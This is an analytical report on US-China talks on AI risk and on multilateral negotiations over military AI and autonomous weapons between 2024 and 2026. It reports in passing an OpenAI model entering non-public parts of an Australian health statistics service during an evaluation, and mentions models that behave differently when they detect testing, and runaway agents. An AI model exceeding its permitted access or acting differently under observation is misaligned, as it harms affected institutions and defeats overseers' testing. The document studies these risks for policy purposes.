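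He defends the statement on long-term grounds. He thought it dangerous that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He later called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it was their first joint position on the subject.

China's long resistance is the best evidence that the statement mattered, since a government does not usually hold out for a year against a statement it sees no drawback in making. The drawbacks seem to have been diplomatic, because China had to differ from Russia and accept an item from the American agenda. The statement is therefore better evidence of China's willingness to deal with the United States than of the state of its nuclear forces. The drawbacks may also have been smaller by November. Biden had two months left in office and Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would build on the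 statement, so China could agree without expecting harder requests to follow soon.

The statement's value now depends mostly on what the governments add to it. Sun suggests bringing in the other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Working out those details would be more useful than adding countries, because it could address the early-warning problem, which the statement leaves out.

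### Did Beijing send the wrong officials?

Several Americans think China's choice of delegates hurt the Geneva talks. Rush Doshi, who led the American negotiations on AI at the time, says Beijing limited the result by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency (The Decoder, *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander make the same complaint.

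China chose Yang's department for the talks over the arms control department, which negotiates on AI governance. Geopolitechs infers from this choice that China saw the talks mainly as a way to manage relations with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate.

The lists of participants support only part of this criticism. China did send technical agencies. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI*, describes the internet regulator as the main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, and the planning commission as the coordinator of AI policy across the government. Both had people in Geneva, as did the science and industry ministries. But no technical official led the delegation, and nothing public shows how expert the other members were. The two heads of the American delegation held national security and diplomatic posts.

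Talks led by a technical agency might have had a different weakness. Sheehan finds that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while those with power often lack the experience or the desire to deal with foreigners. The internet regulator, for instance, has direct access to the party's top leaders but little practice in discussing technical rules with foreign governments.

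Ryan Hass, a former White House official, instead blamed poor diplomatic preparation. On a Brookings podcast, he called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. This explanation fits Singer's evidence at least as well as Singer's own emphasis does. If Beijing expected to discuss export controls, it made sense to put a diplomat who handled US relations in charge. An engineer with the same instructions would have made the same complaint. The Americans had also said before they left that they were not seeking any particular result.

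The Lima agreement is a rough test of the two explanations. Chinese diplomats rejected human control of nuclear weapons in May, and six months later Xi accepted it, most likely through a channel run by Wang, China's foreign minister. The same institution was involved both times, so it cannot have been the obstacle. The difference was the mandate. The negotiator's rank also changed, since Wang sits on the party's Politburo and Yang only heads a department, but even Wang could not have accepted the sentence without Xi's approval.

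The comparison is limited because governments need technical staff to decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but not to agree that humans should decide on nuclear war. Asia Society argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps, the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process". Doshi's criticism would therefore apply more strongly to a second round, once the governments had agreed on what to discuss.

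Military officials might also have been useful at that stage. Officers know how a warning centre checks an alarm and how long it has to do so, and an agreement on AI in early warning would need that knowledge. China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include defence departments. But given the PLA's earlier refusals, an American general in Geneva could well have met only Chinese civilians who had nothing to discuss with him.

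## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026

Official talks on AI risk resumed in 2026 after a gap of about two years, this time led by trade negotiators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI risk in September, alongside tariffs and rare earths. Within a week, their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, the two presidents also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

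### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says he and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had also agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date and named no officials.

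Specialists disagreed about how valuable this was. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for bilateral talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The cautious view gained some support over the next four months, since the first exchange did not take place until 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House.

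Bessent and He met that day at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters for the eighth round of their trade consultations. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera report, adds that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, took part and that a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November headed the agenda. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent then told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main dangers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He listed two, neither of them specifically military: runaway agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

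On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that He and Bessent, the lead officials for their countries, had held the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats had already discussed AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. The ministry expected to stay in touch about follow-up work through the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

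### What the trade channel gained and cost

The clearest gain was access to the two presidents. He Lifeng attended Xi's meeting with Trump on 24 September, and Bessent travelled to China for the presidents' November meeting. The 2024 Geneva talks had no leaders this senior and never reached a second round. The American proposal of 20 September was announced as a result less than a week later.

That speed was possible partly because the presidents had already agreed in May to hold talks and a state visit gave officials a deadline. The trade mechanism also helped, because it had been meeting regularly and both leaders were following it closely. Using it presumably also meant that the negotiators did not need the consent of the PLA, which had twice kept AI off the agenda of military talks.

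None of the published accounts of the September meetings names a defence official. The New York accounts name Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the White House talks lists Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and He Lifeng "and others", so an officer could have attended without being listed, though hardly as a leading participant.

On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, American and Chinese military officers were in Shanghai for their separate yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air. The reported agenda for those talks did not include AI. Nobody responsible for the weapons seems to have helped draft what the leaders agreed about them.

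Assigning the AI dialogue to trade officials also brings it closer to the dispute over chips. Chinese diplomats in Geneva had turned the conversation to American export controls, and a Chinese vice premier in charge of trade has even more reason to do so. Bessent has limited room to respond because the Commerce Department runs the controls, and in November he had to play down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how strict they should be. Although Bessent can discuss tariffs with some authority, he cannot offer changes in how American forces use AI.

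So far the dispute has not stopped the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later. The military channels have a worse record, as China closed several of them in 2022. However, Xi was hosting the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week, and snubbing a guest would have done him more harm than cancelling a meeting of officers.

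### The September texts compared

The two governments issued separate texts rather than a joint one. The White House published its version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese version followed on 26 September in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and a foreign ministry list of outcomes.

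| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

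The two governments' announcements match line for line in substance, so officials must have settled the substance together, but they use different names for the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing continued to call it AI in its own announcement.

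This disagreement matters because not everyone uses the two terms for the same thing. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but most researchers use the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. An incident channel for AI in general would cover a faulty targeting program that armies could buy today, while a channel for superintelligence in the researchers' sense might not cover any system now in use. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

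It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is in charge. The commerce ministry placed follow-up work under the trade mechanism, while the foreign ministry listed the dialogue as a result of the presidents' summit. These descriptions are compatible if He Lifeng chairs both the trade mechanism and the dialogue. But the two ministries would send different people, and the Geneva talks showed how much the lead department can affect what a delegation wants to discuss.

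Xi went further in the talks themselves. According to the Chinese account, he called for both countries to prevent the misuse of AI, keep the technology under human control, and build on their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last phrase is probably a complaint about export controls. In the same account, Trump said only that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The account does not report that he endorsed Xi's position on human control. Lonergan notes that Xi's wording on human control echoes what he and Biden had said in Lima about nuclear weapons.

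The two governments have partly switched public positions since 2024, when Washington sought commitments on human control and Beijing resisted them. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a similar contrast on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Yet the United States proposed the incident channel. Trump seems to object to rules that would slow American companies, and a telephone line would not slow them.

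### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent gave the only detailed description of a military element in another CNBC interview the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that he described an agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions and called the understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

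He described it in three different ways within a few minutes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A military lawyer would treat these as three different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because the crew may have only seconds to react. If the software in such a gun counts as SI, the first version forbids automatic fire. The third version allows it, because nobody is launching an operation. If a general orders an attack by several hundred drones that then choose their own targets, the attack complies with the third version, because a human launched it, but breaks the first. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether "autonomous" refers to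 the whole attack or to each drone.

Bessent did not say what makes an action "major". It could depend on the number of troops, the type of weapon, the expected deaths or the level of command that has to approve the order. A military officer in the talks would have been most useful on this question, because armed forces already have detailed rules on which commander may authorise what. Negotiators could have used one of those levels of command to define "major".

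"Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" that the two countries used in Lima, although the Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons. A case from September shows how little involvement can guarantee. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a Chinese state television report that cites CNN, describes how an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped to write it. People were involved throughout, so the boarding would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions, none of which requires the second check that prevented it.

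The evidence that Xi agreed to this comes from the American side. Reuters quotes Bessent but no Chinese official. Udinmwen (2026), writing nine days after the meeting in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also attributes the understanding to the US government and adds that neither side had explained how it would work. It is plausible that Xi agreed, given his September remarks on human control, but "human control of AI" is much vaguer than a rule about starting military operations. A Chinese text with comparable wording, which the Lima statement had from the first day, would be far better evidence than a television interview.

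The understanding would also have no effect on soldiers without orders. Bessent mentioned none, and he is outside the military chain of command. An American order would have to come from Trump or the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who signed a strategy early in 2026 to make the US armed forces "AI-first". A Chinese order would come from the Central Military Commission. Neither government is known to have planned to let software start a war, so both could probably comply with the third version without issuing any orders, and compliance would then mean as little as it did under the old whaling quotas.

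### The incident channel

Bessent described the purpose of the channel most fully in a speech on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have published very little else. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

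It is unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already running. More than a month later, Bessent still described it as something the countries were establishing, and the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised his speech as saying that the dialogue in Shenzhen would create it. Bessent's account is safer to rely on because he is closer to the negotiations. Rudd may have meant that officials had begun to use existing contacts for the purpose. He did not mention any message sent over the channel, and EconoTimes did not report that it had been used.

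Chinese commentary has been more specific about what is missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, quotes someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November. It suggests that they first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. It also suggests bringing more countries into the discussion. Bessent's list for November also included alerts, but his other topics were checking advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of consequential decisions.

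A Chinese outlet's call for deadlines and consequences is a little surprising, because Beijing has often left American calls unanswered. But Beijing has tended to answer when it needed information from the caller, and it would need information from a caller warning about a rogue AI agent. The difficulty is more likely to be in sending the warning, because a government has to admit quickly that a system built in its own country has gone wrong.

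A government may not know that an incident has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. 陈 reports that the company noticed only during a review in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If the service had been Chinese and Washington had promised to report incidents within a day of learning about them, Beijing would still have waited until August at the earliest. Governments cannot pass on such incidents until companies report them, so Yuyuan Tantian's questions about deadlines also apply to domestic law, at least for incidents that start in private laboratories.

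The Moscow-Washington hotline, or "red telephone", is only partly helpful as a comparison. The two governments signed the memorandum for it in June 1963 and had it running in August. The cable carried messages between leaders, who could decide for themselves when to send one. An AI alert will usually start with engineers and duty officers, who need a rule for when to send one. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The American merchant ship case would be hard for any such rule to handle. A rule based on damage would exclude it, because nothing happened in the end, while a rule that included near misses would cover it but require armed forces to disclose mistakes they would much rather keep to themselves.

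### Confidence-building, and a habit of talking

Lonergan classifies the September plans as confidence-building measures and points out that they leave the balance of AI power between the two countries unchanged. In her view, they succeed if they make each government less likely to misread the other, even if both keep building the same systems. She thinks both governments see a trade-off between the risks of AI and its large military advantages in everything from intelligence analysis to targeting. A Chinese position paper of 2021 already warned of "strategic miscalculation". She adds that Beijing also considers the security of the party and the regime. This could cause trouble for the channel, since Chinese officials might regard an American chatbot that spreads hostile political content as an incident, while American officials almost certainly would not.

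She published her article on 6 November, before the Shenzhen meeting. A promise not to start major operations without a human would limit the use of weapons, so it would be a form of arms control as defined here, though a very weak one without verification. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks it is too early for arms control. When asked at a Brookings event in October whether it was a suitable framework, he replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would start with standards and principles.

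Two other speakers at the event made modest proposals. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which the governments would first discuss incidents that are already public and share more as they gain confidence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on questions such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Both hoped the November round would turn the talks into a regular series. Chan also stressed the value of approval from China's top leadership, which the Bessent-He channel already had.

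Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". They write, in an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They last revised the analysis a few hours before the White House published its fact sheet, but this description still holds because the two sides announced a plan and signed nothing. The US-Soviet naval reviews support their case for regular talks, though Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 despite more than twenty years of regular meetings.

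Much of the commentary expresses doubts about trust. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but expected mistrust and commercial rivalry to make this difficult. Bessent, announcing the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but insisted that the understanding itself had nothing to do with competition.

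It is unclear whether the November exchange met these hopes. According to EconoTimes, two days before the Shenzhen summit the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, so the exchange may have taken place alongside the summit. The Reuters report of his interview describes only the presidents' meeting.

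### A design modelled on the maritime talks

The most developed proposal for what should come next is the "AI Risk and Incident Dialogue" that Godek and Elmgren designed for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another American think tank. The two countries would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, exchange routine information about them and about domestic rules, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. The review comes closest to what made the 1972 naval agreement work, and it is missing from Bessent's description of the channel. It would let a country that had been alerted to an incident ask why it happened, and complain if the same thing happened again.

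The proposal takes its format from the MMCA, the 1998 maritime agreement. Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead a coordinating group, and the governments would set up its subgroups in phases. Some subgroups would cover military matters and others non-military ones, and both kinds would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the defence telephone link, would handle military AI "in the physical world". For example, a near-collision between an American destroyer and a Chinese drone boat would go to the officers who already discuss such incidents.

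Dividing the dialogue into civilian and military subgroups has practical advantages. Companies could explain a runaway AI agent to Chinese officials without military officers present, and officers could discuss drones without revealing anything to a competitor's engineers. If Beijing suspended the military subgroup during a dispute over Taiwan, the civilian one might continue. Trade officials could still coordinate the work, which would preserve its access to the presidents.

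But some incidents will not fit within one subgroup. Suppose that an AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese port that also serves the navy. In the first hours, nobody in Beijing would know whether an American company had lost control of a model or the US military had launched an attack, and the channel exists so that Beijing can find out. The alert would have to go to the coordinating group, or to both subgroups at once, and someone on duty would have to be able to reach both a company's engineers and a military command. The design would work better if the governments agreed on that route before dividing the subjects between the subgroups.

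The military subgroup also needs the PLA to take part, which it has so far refused to do on AI. Godek and Elmgren propose asking the MMCA delegations to take on part of the subject, but these are working-level officers who cannot add it to their agenda without approval from above. Trump and Xi could give that approval at their next meeting, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but Reuters expects them to be busy with import duties and the future of the tariff truce.

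## Defence officials and diplomats in multilateral talks on military AI

Biden and Xi needed only each other's consent to declare in Lima that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Talks among many states are harder, and since 2023 governments have discussed military AI in two kinds of forum in parallel. Defence ministries play a large part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and in a Political Declaration that the United States drew up. Disarmament diplomats lead the UN General Assembly debates and the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

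The summits have produced three texts in three years. The diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and in November 2026 they could not agree even to negotiate a treaty. Because the two forums adopt texts under very different rules, their records are weak evidence that defence officials are better than diplomats at reaching agreement.

### Who takes part

The labels "defence" and "diplomatic" are imprecise. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries jointly hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, and their South Korean counterparts hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. Companies, researchers and campaign groups attend the summits alongside officials. A foreign ministry arms control official led the Chinese delegation at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The State Department and the Pentagon ran the Political Declaration together.

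Military expertise also reaches the diplomats' meetings. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the CCW expert group from 2024 to 2026. He explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, that the group was required by its mandate to draw on legal, military and technological expertise. Governments choose their own delegations, so an ambassador may well read out text written by a defence ministry lawyer.

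The forums differ more in how they handle a government's objection to a draft. At a REAIM summit, a government can decline to endorse the text while the others go ahead. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives the endorsements for the first two summits. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, lists the endorsers of the third.

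| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, final version November 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| First General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | For | Abstained | Against |
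| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| CCW expert group report, September 2026 | Consensus | Accepted after cuts | Accepted | Accepted after cuts |
| CCW review conference mandate, November 2026 | Consensus | Accepted after opposing treaty talks | Accepted | Accepted after opposing treaty talks |

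None of these texts is binding. Russia's absence from the first summit also made agreement there easier. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, but the chair of a CCW meeting cannot exclude it.

### Three summits and a declaration

The 2023 Call to Action was general enough for both Washington and Beijing to endorse. According to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, China endorsed neither of the first two texts. This seems to be a mix-up between the two, since China declined only the second.

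Bonnie Jenkins, an American under secretary of state, announced the Political Declaration at the same summit in The Hague. The United States revised it with other governments and opened it for endorsement nine months later, in November. Its ten measures include legal reviews of weapons, testing, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The text was weakened in this faster forum too, when the United States dropped the first version's call for human control over nuclear weapons before seeking endorsements.

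*Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña document, is the most practical of the REAIM texts (REAIM, 2026). It asks armed forces to train operators before they use an AI system in operations, to limit each system to the uses it has been tested for, and to keep records that allow investigators to trace a mistake. It suggests that governments appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, share methods for legal reviews with other states, and consider arrangements for communicating with them in a crisis. Better records might have helped the US forces that nearly boarded a merchant ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake.

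But the document's operative verb is "invite", and many of the suggestions have a qualification such as "where feasible", so a government can endorse all of it without changing what it does. On the scale used for the other cases, it is a political commitment at the weakest end, and part of it is only advice. According to RSIS, it also omits three of the five main recommendations of a commission that the REAIM process had set up: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue, and a network of experts to help governments that lack their own.

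Even so, support fell. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed on the day, 40 had signed three weeks later, and the Spanish list now has 45 names. Some governments may have found the practical detail harder to accept than the earlier generalities. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports that, according to several delegates, some countries also hesitated to sign joint agreements of any kind because relations between the United States and its European allies were so uncertain. The summit also took place months later than planned, losing momentum in RSIS's view, and nobody has announced a fourth.

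### The expert group's report

The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The early years produced little. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* describes how delegates from 88 states ended the August 2018 session by approving a report whose only recommendation was to continue the talks.

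In 2023 the parties gave the group the more demanding task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, or about six working weeks, so some of the slowness was due to limited meeting time. The parties' own annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

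The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result monumental. The report affirms that the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons, requires human judgement and control over their use, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. It also contains an agreed description of these weapons, which a decade of talks had lacked. It describes them as combinations of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

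EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains why this wording may cause trouble later. Earlier drafts, including GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which covered only parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The final version requires only that the parts operate "together". Read literally, it could cover any sensor in a network that might feed information to a weapon, and governments might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair said that the old and new wording meant the same thing. The delegations have thus agreed on the wording without settling how much it covers, and a negotiation would probably reopen the question.

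The report lost several safeguards on the last day of the talks. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that morning that diplomats doubted there would be any agreement. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which summarises the Washington Post's account of the closed session that followed, says the United States and Russia forced out a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI. Xinhua adds that they removed the demands that systems work predictably and reliably, and that users take ethics into account. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

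Austria complained soon afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Yet Austria and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) both described what remained as a sufficient basis for a treaty. Austria and Human Rights Watch had an incentive to say so, because the next decision was only ten weeks away. But the agreed elements were probably worth keeping, because they amount to a shared understanding that includes Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and no REAIM text has included all three.

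### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By then most of the governments involved wanted a treaty. At the beginning of the March 2026 session, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 40 states in favour of starting negotiations, and by the end it counted more than 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reported that 66 of these were parties to the Convention. During the November review conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98, including states that were merely open to the idea.

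Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama turned this support into a proposal for the expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The United States preferred to leave controls to individual governments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which did not commit it to either side.

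The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Magnus Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the drafting closely. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), he describes the majority gradually giving way on the last night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

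The parties agreed on this just before five on Saturday morning. The group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had urged states in an August working paper (ICRC, 2026) to keep the draft's prohibitions, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Both reactions are fair, because the group has a more concrete task than it had in 2023, but the conference never decided whether to negotiate law, which was its aim.

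Løvold also reports a rumour that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the delegation was in the same position as the vice-admiral sent only to listen, and replacing its diplomats with officers would have made no difference.

### What the consensus rule does

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, gave a simpler explanation for the result: "Diplomats are very slow" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

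A consensus rule can block a text even when each government is very likely to accept it. Suppose that each of the 128 parties has a one per cent chance of refusing a given text and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. A summit that did not require consensus would collect about 127 endorsements on average from the same governments, and its hosts would consider that a success. Real governments do not decide independently, and the odds under consensus were worse in November because Russia was almost certain to refuse.

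The rule also changes how governments bargain. A state that is content with no agreement can wait, while those that want one make concessions as the deadline approaches. This is why nearly all the concessions in November came from the majority. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This leaves out a 2003 protocol, but that protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war and does not limit any weapon.

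Diplomats have moved much faster outside the CCW. After it failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere, and 122 states signed it fourteen months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007, and 94 states signed the following year. Foreign ministries led both efforts and many of the same governments took part, but this time no government could veto the text. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

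Votes in the General Assembly provide similar evidence. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the Assembly passed both. In 2025 it also passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, but RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. These resolutions are not binding, so they cannot make a nuclear power change its procedures.

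The consensus rule therefore explains why the CCW's texts are late and weak, but not why the United States and China did not endorse the text of the A Coruña summit, where no state had a veto. The large military powers have become less willing to accept any common text on AI in weapons. Their reluctance weakens any text that needs consensus, while a summit can adopt a somewhat stronger text without them. Defenders of the CCW prefer the weaker text, because they think rules on autonomous weapons achieve little without the states that build most of these weapons. Russia calls the Convention the best possible platform for the subject, though it is also where a Russian objection would have the most effect.

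### Looking for effects at home

It is very hard to tell whether endorsing states have changed their doctrine, weapons reviews or training, because none of these texts requires governments to report what they have done. Even if governments did report, some of the measures would not show a change. *Pathways to Action* asks states to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, but Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires most of the 45 endorsers to review every new weapon. A new review procedure in one of these states might be evidence that the REAIM text had an effect if the order creating the procedure cited the text, or if the government had never carried out such reviews before.

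The diplomats' forum has come closer to producing reports. After the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, the UN secretary-general published a study that included governments' statements of their views and policies. The statements are voluntary and governments can make them flattering, but outsiders can compare them with what those governments later do.

In the American case, which is the best documented, national policy seems to have shaped the international text. The Pentagon issued its current directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a few weeks before Jenkins announced the Political Declaration, and the two have much in common. By endorsing the declaration, the United States mostly promised to do what its own rules already required, so its compliance would be weak evidence of the declaration's effect. The declaration may have mattered more to smaller endorsers that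 had no policy of their own, but the least is known about those governments.

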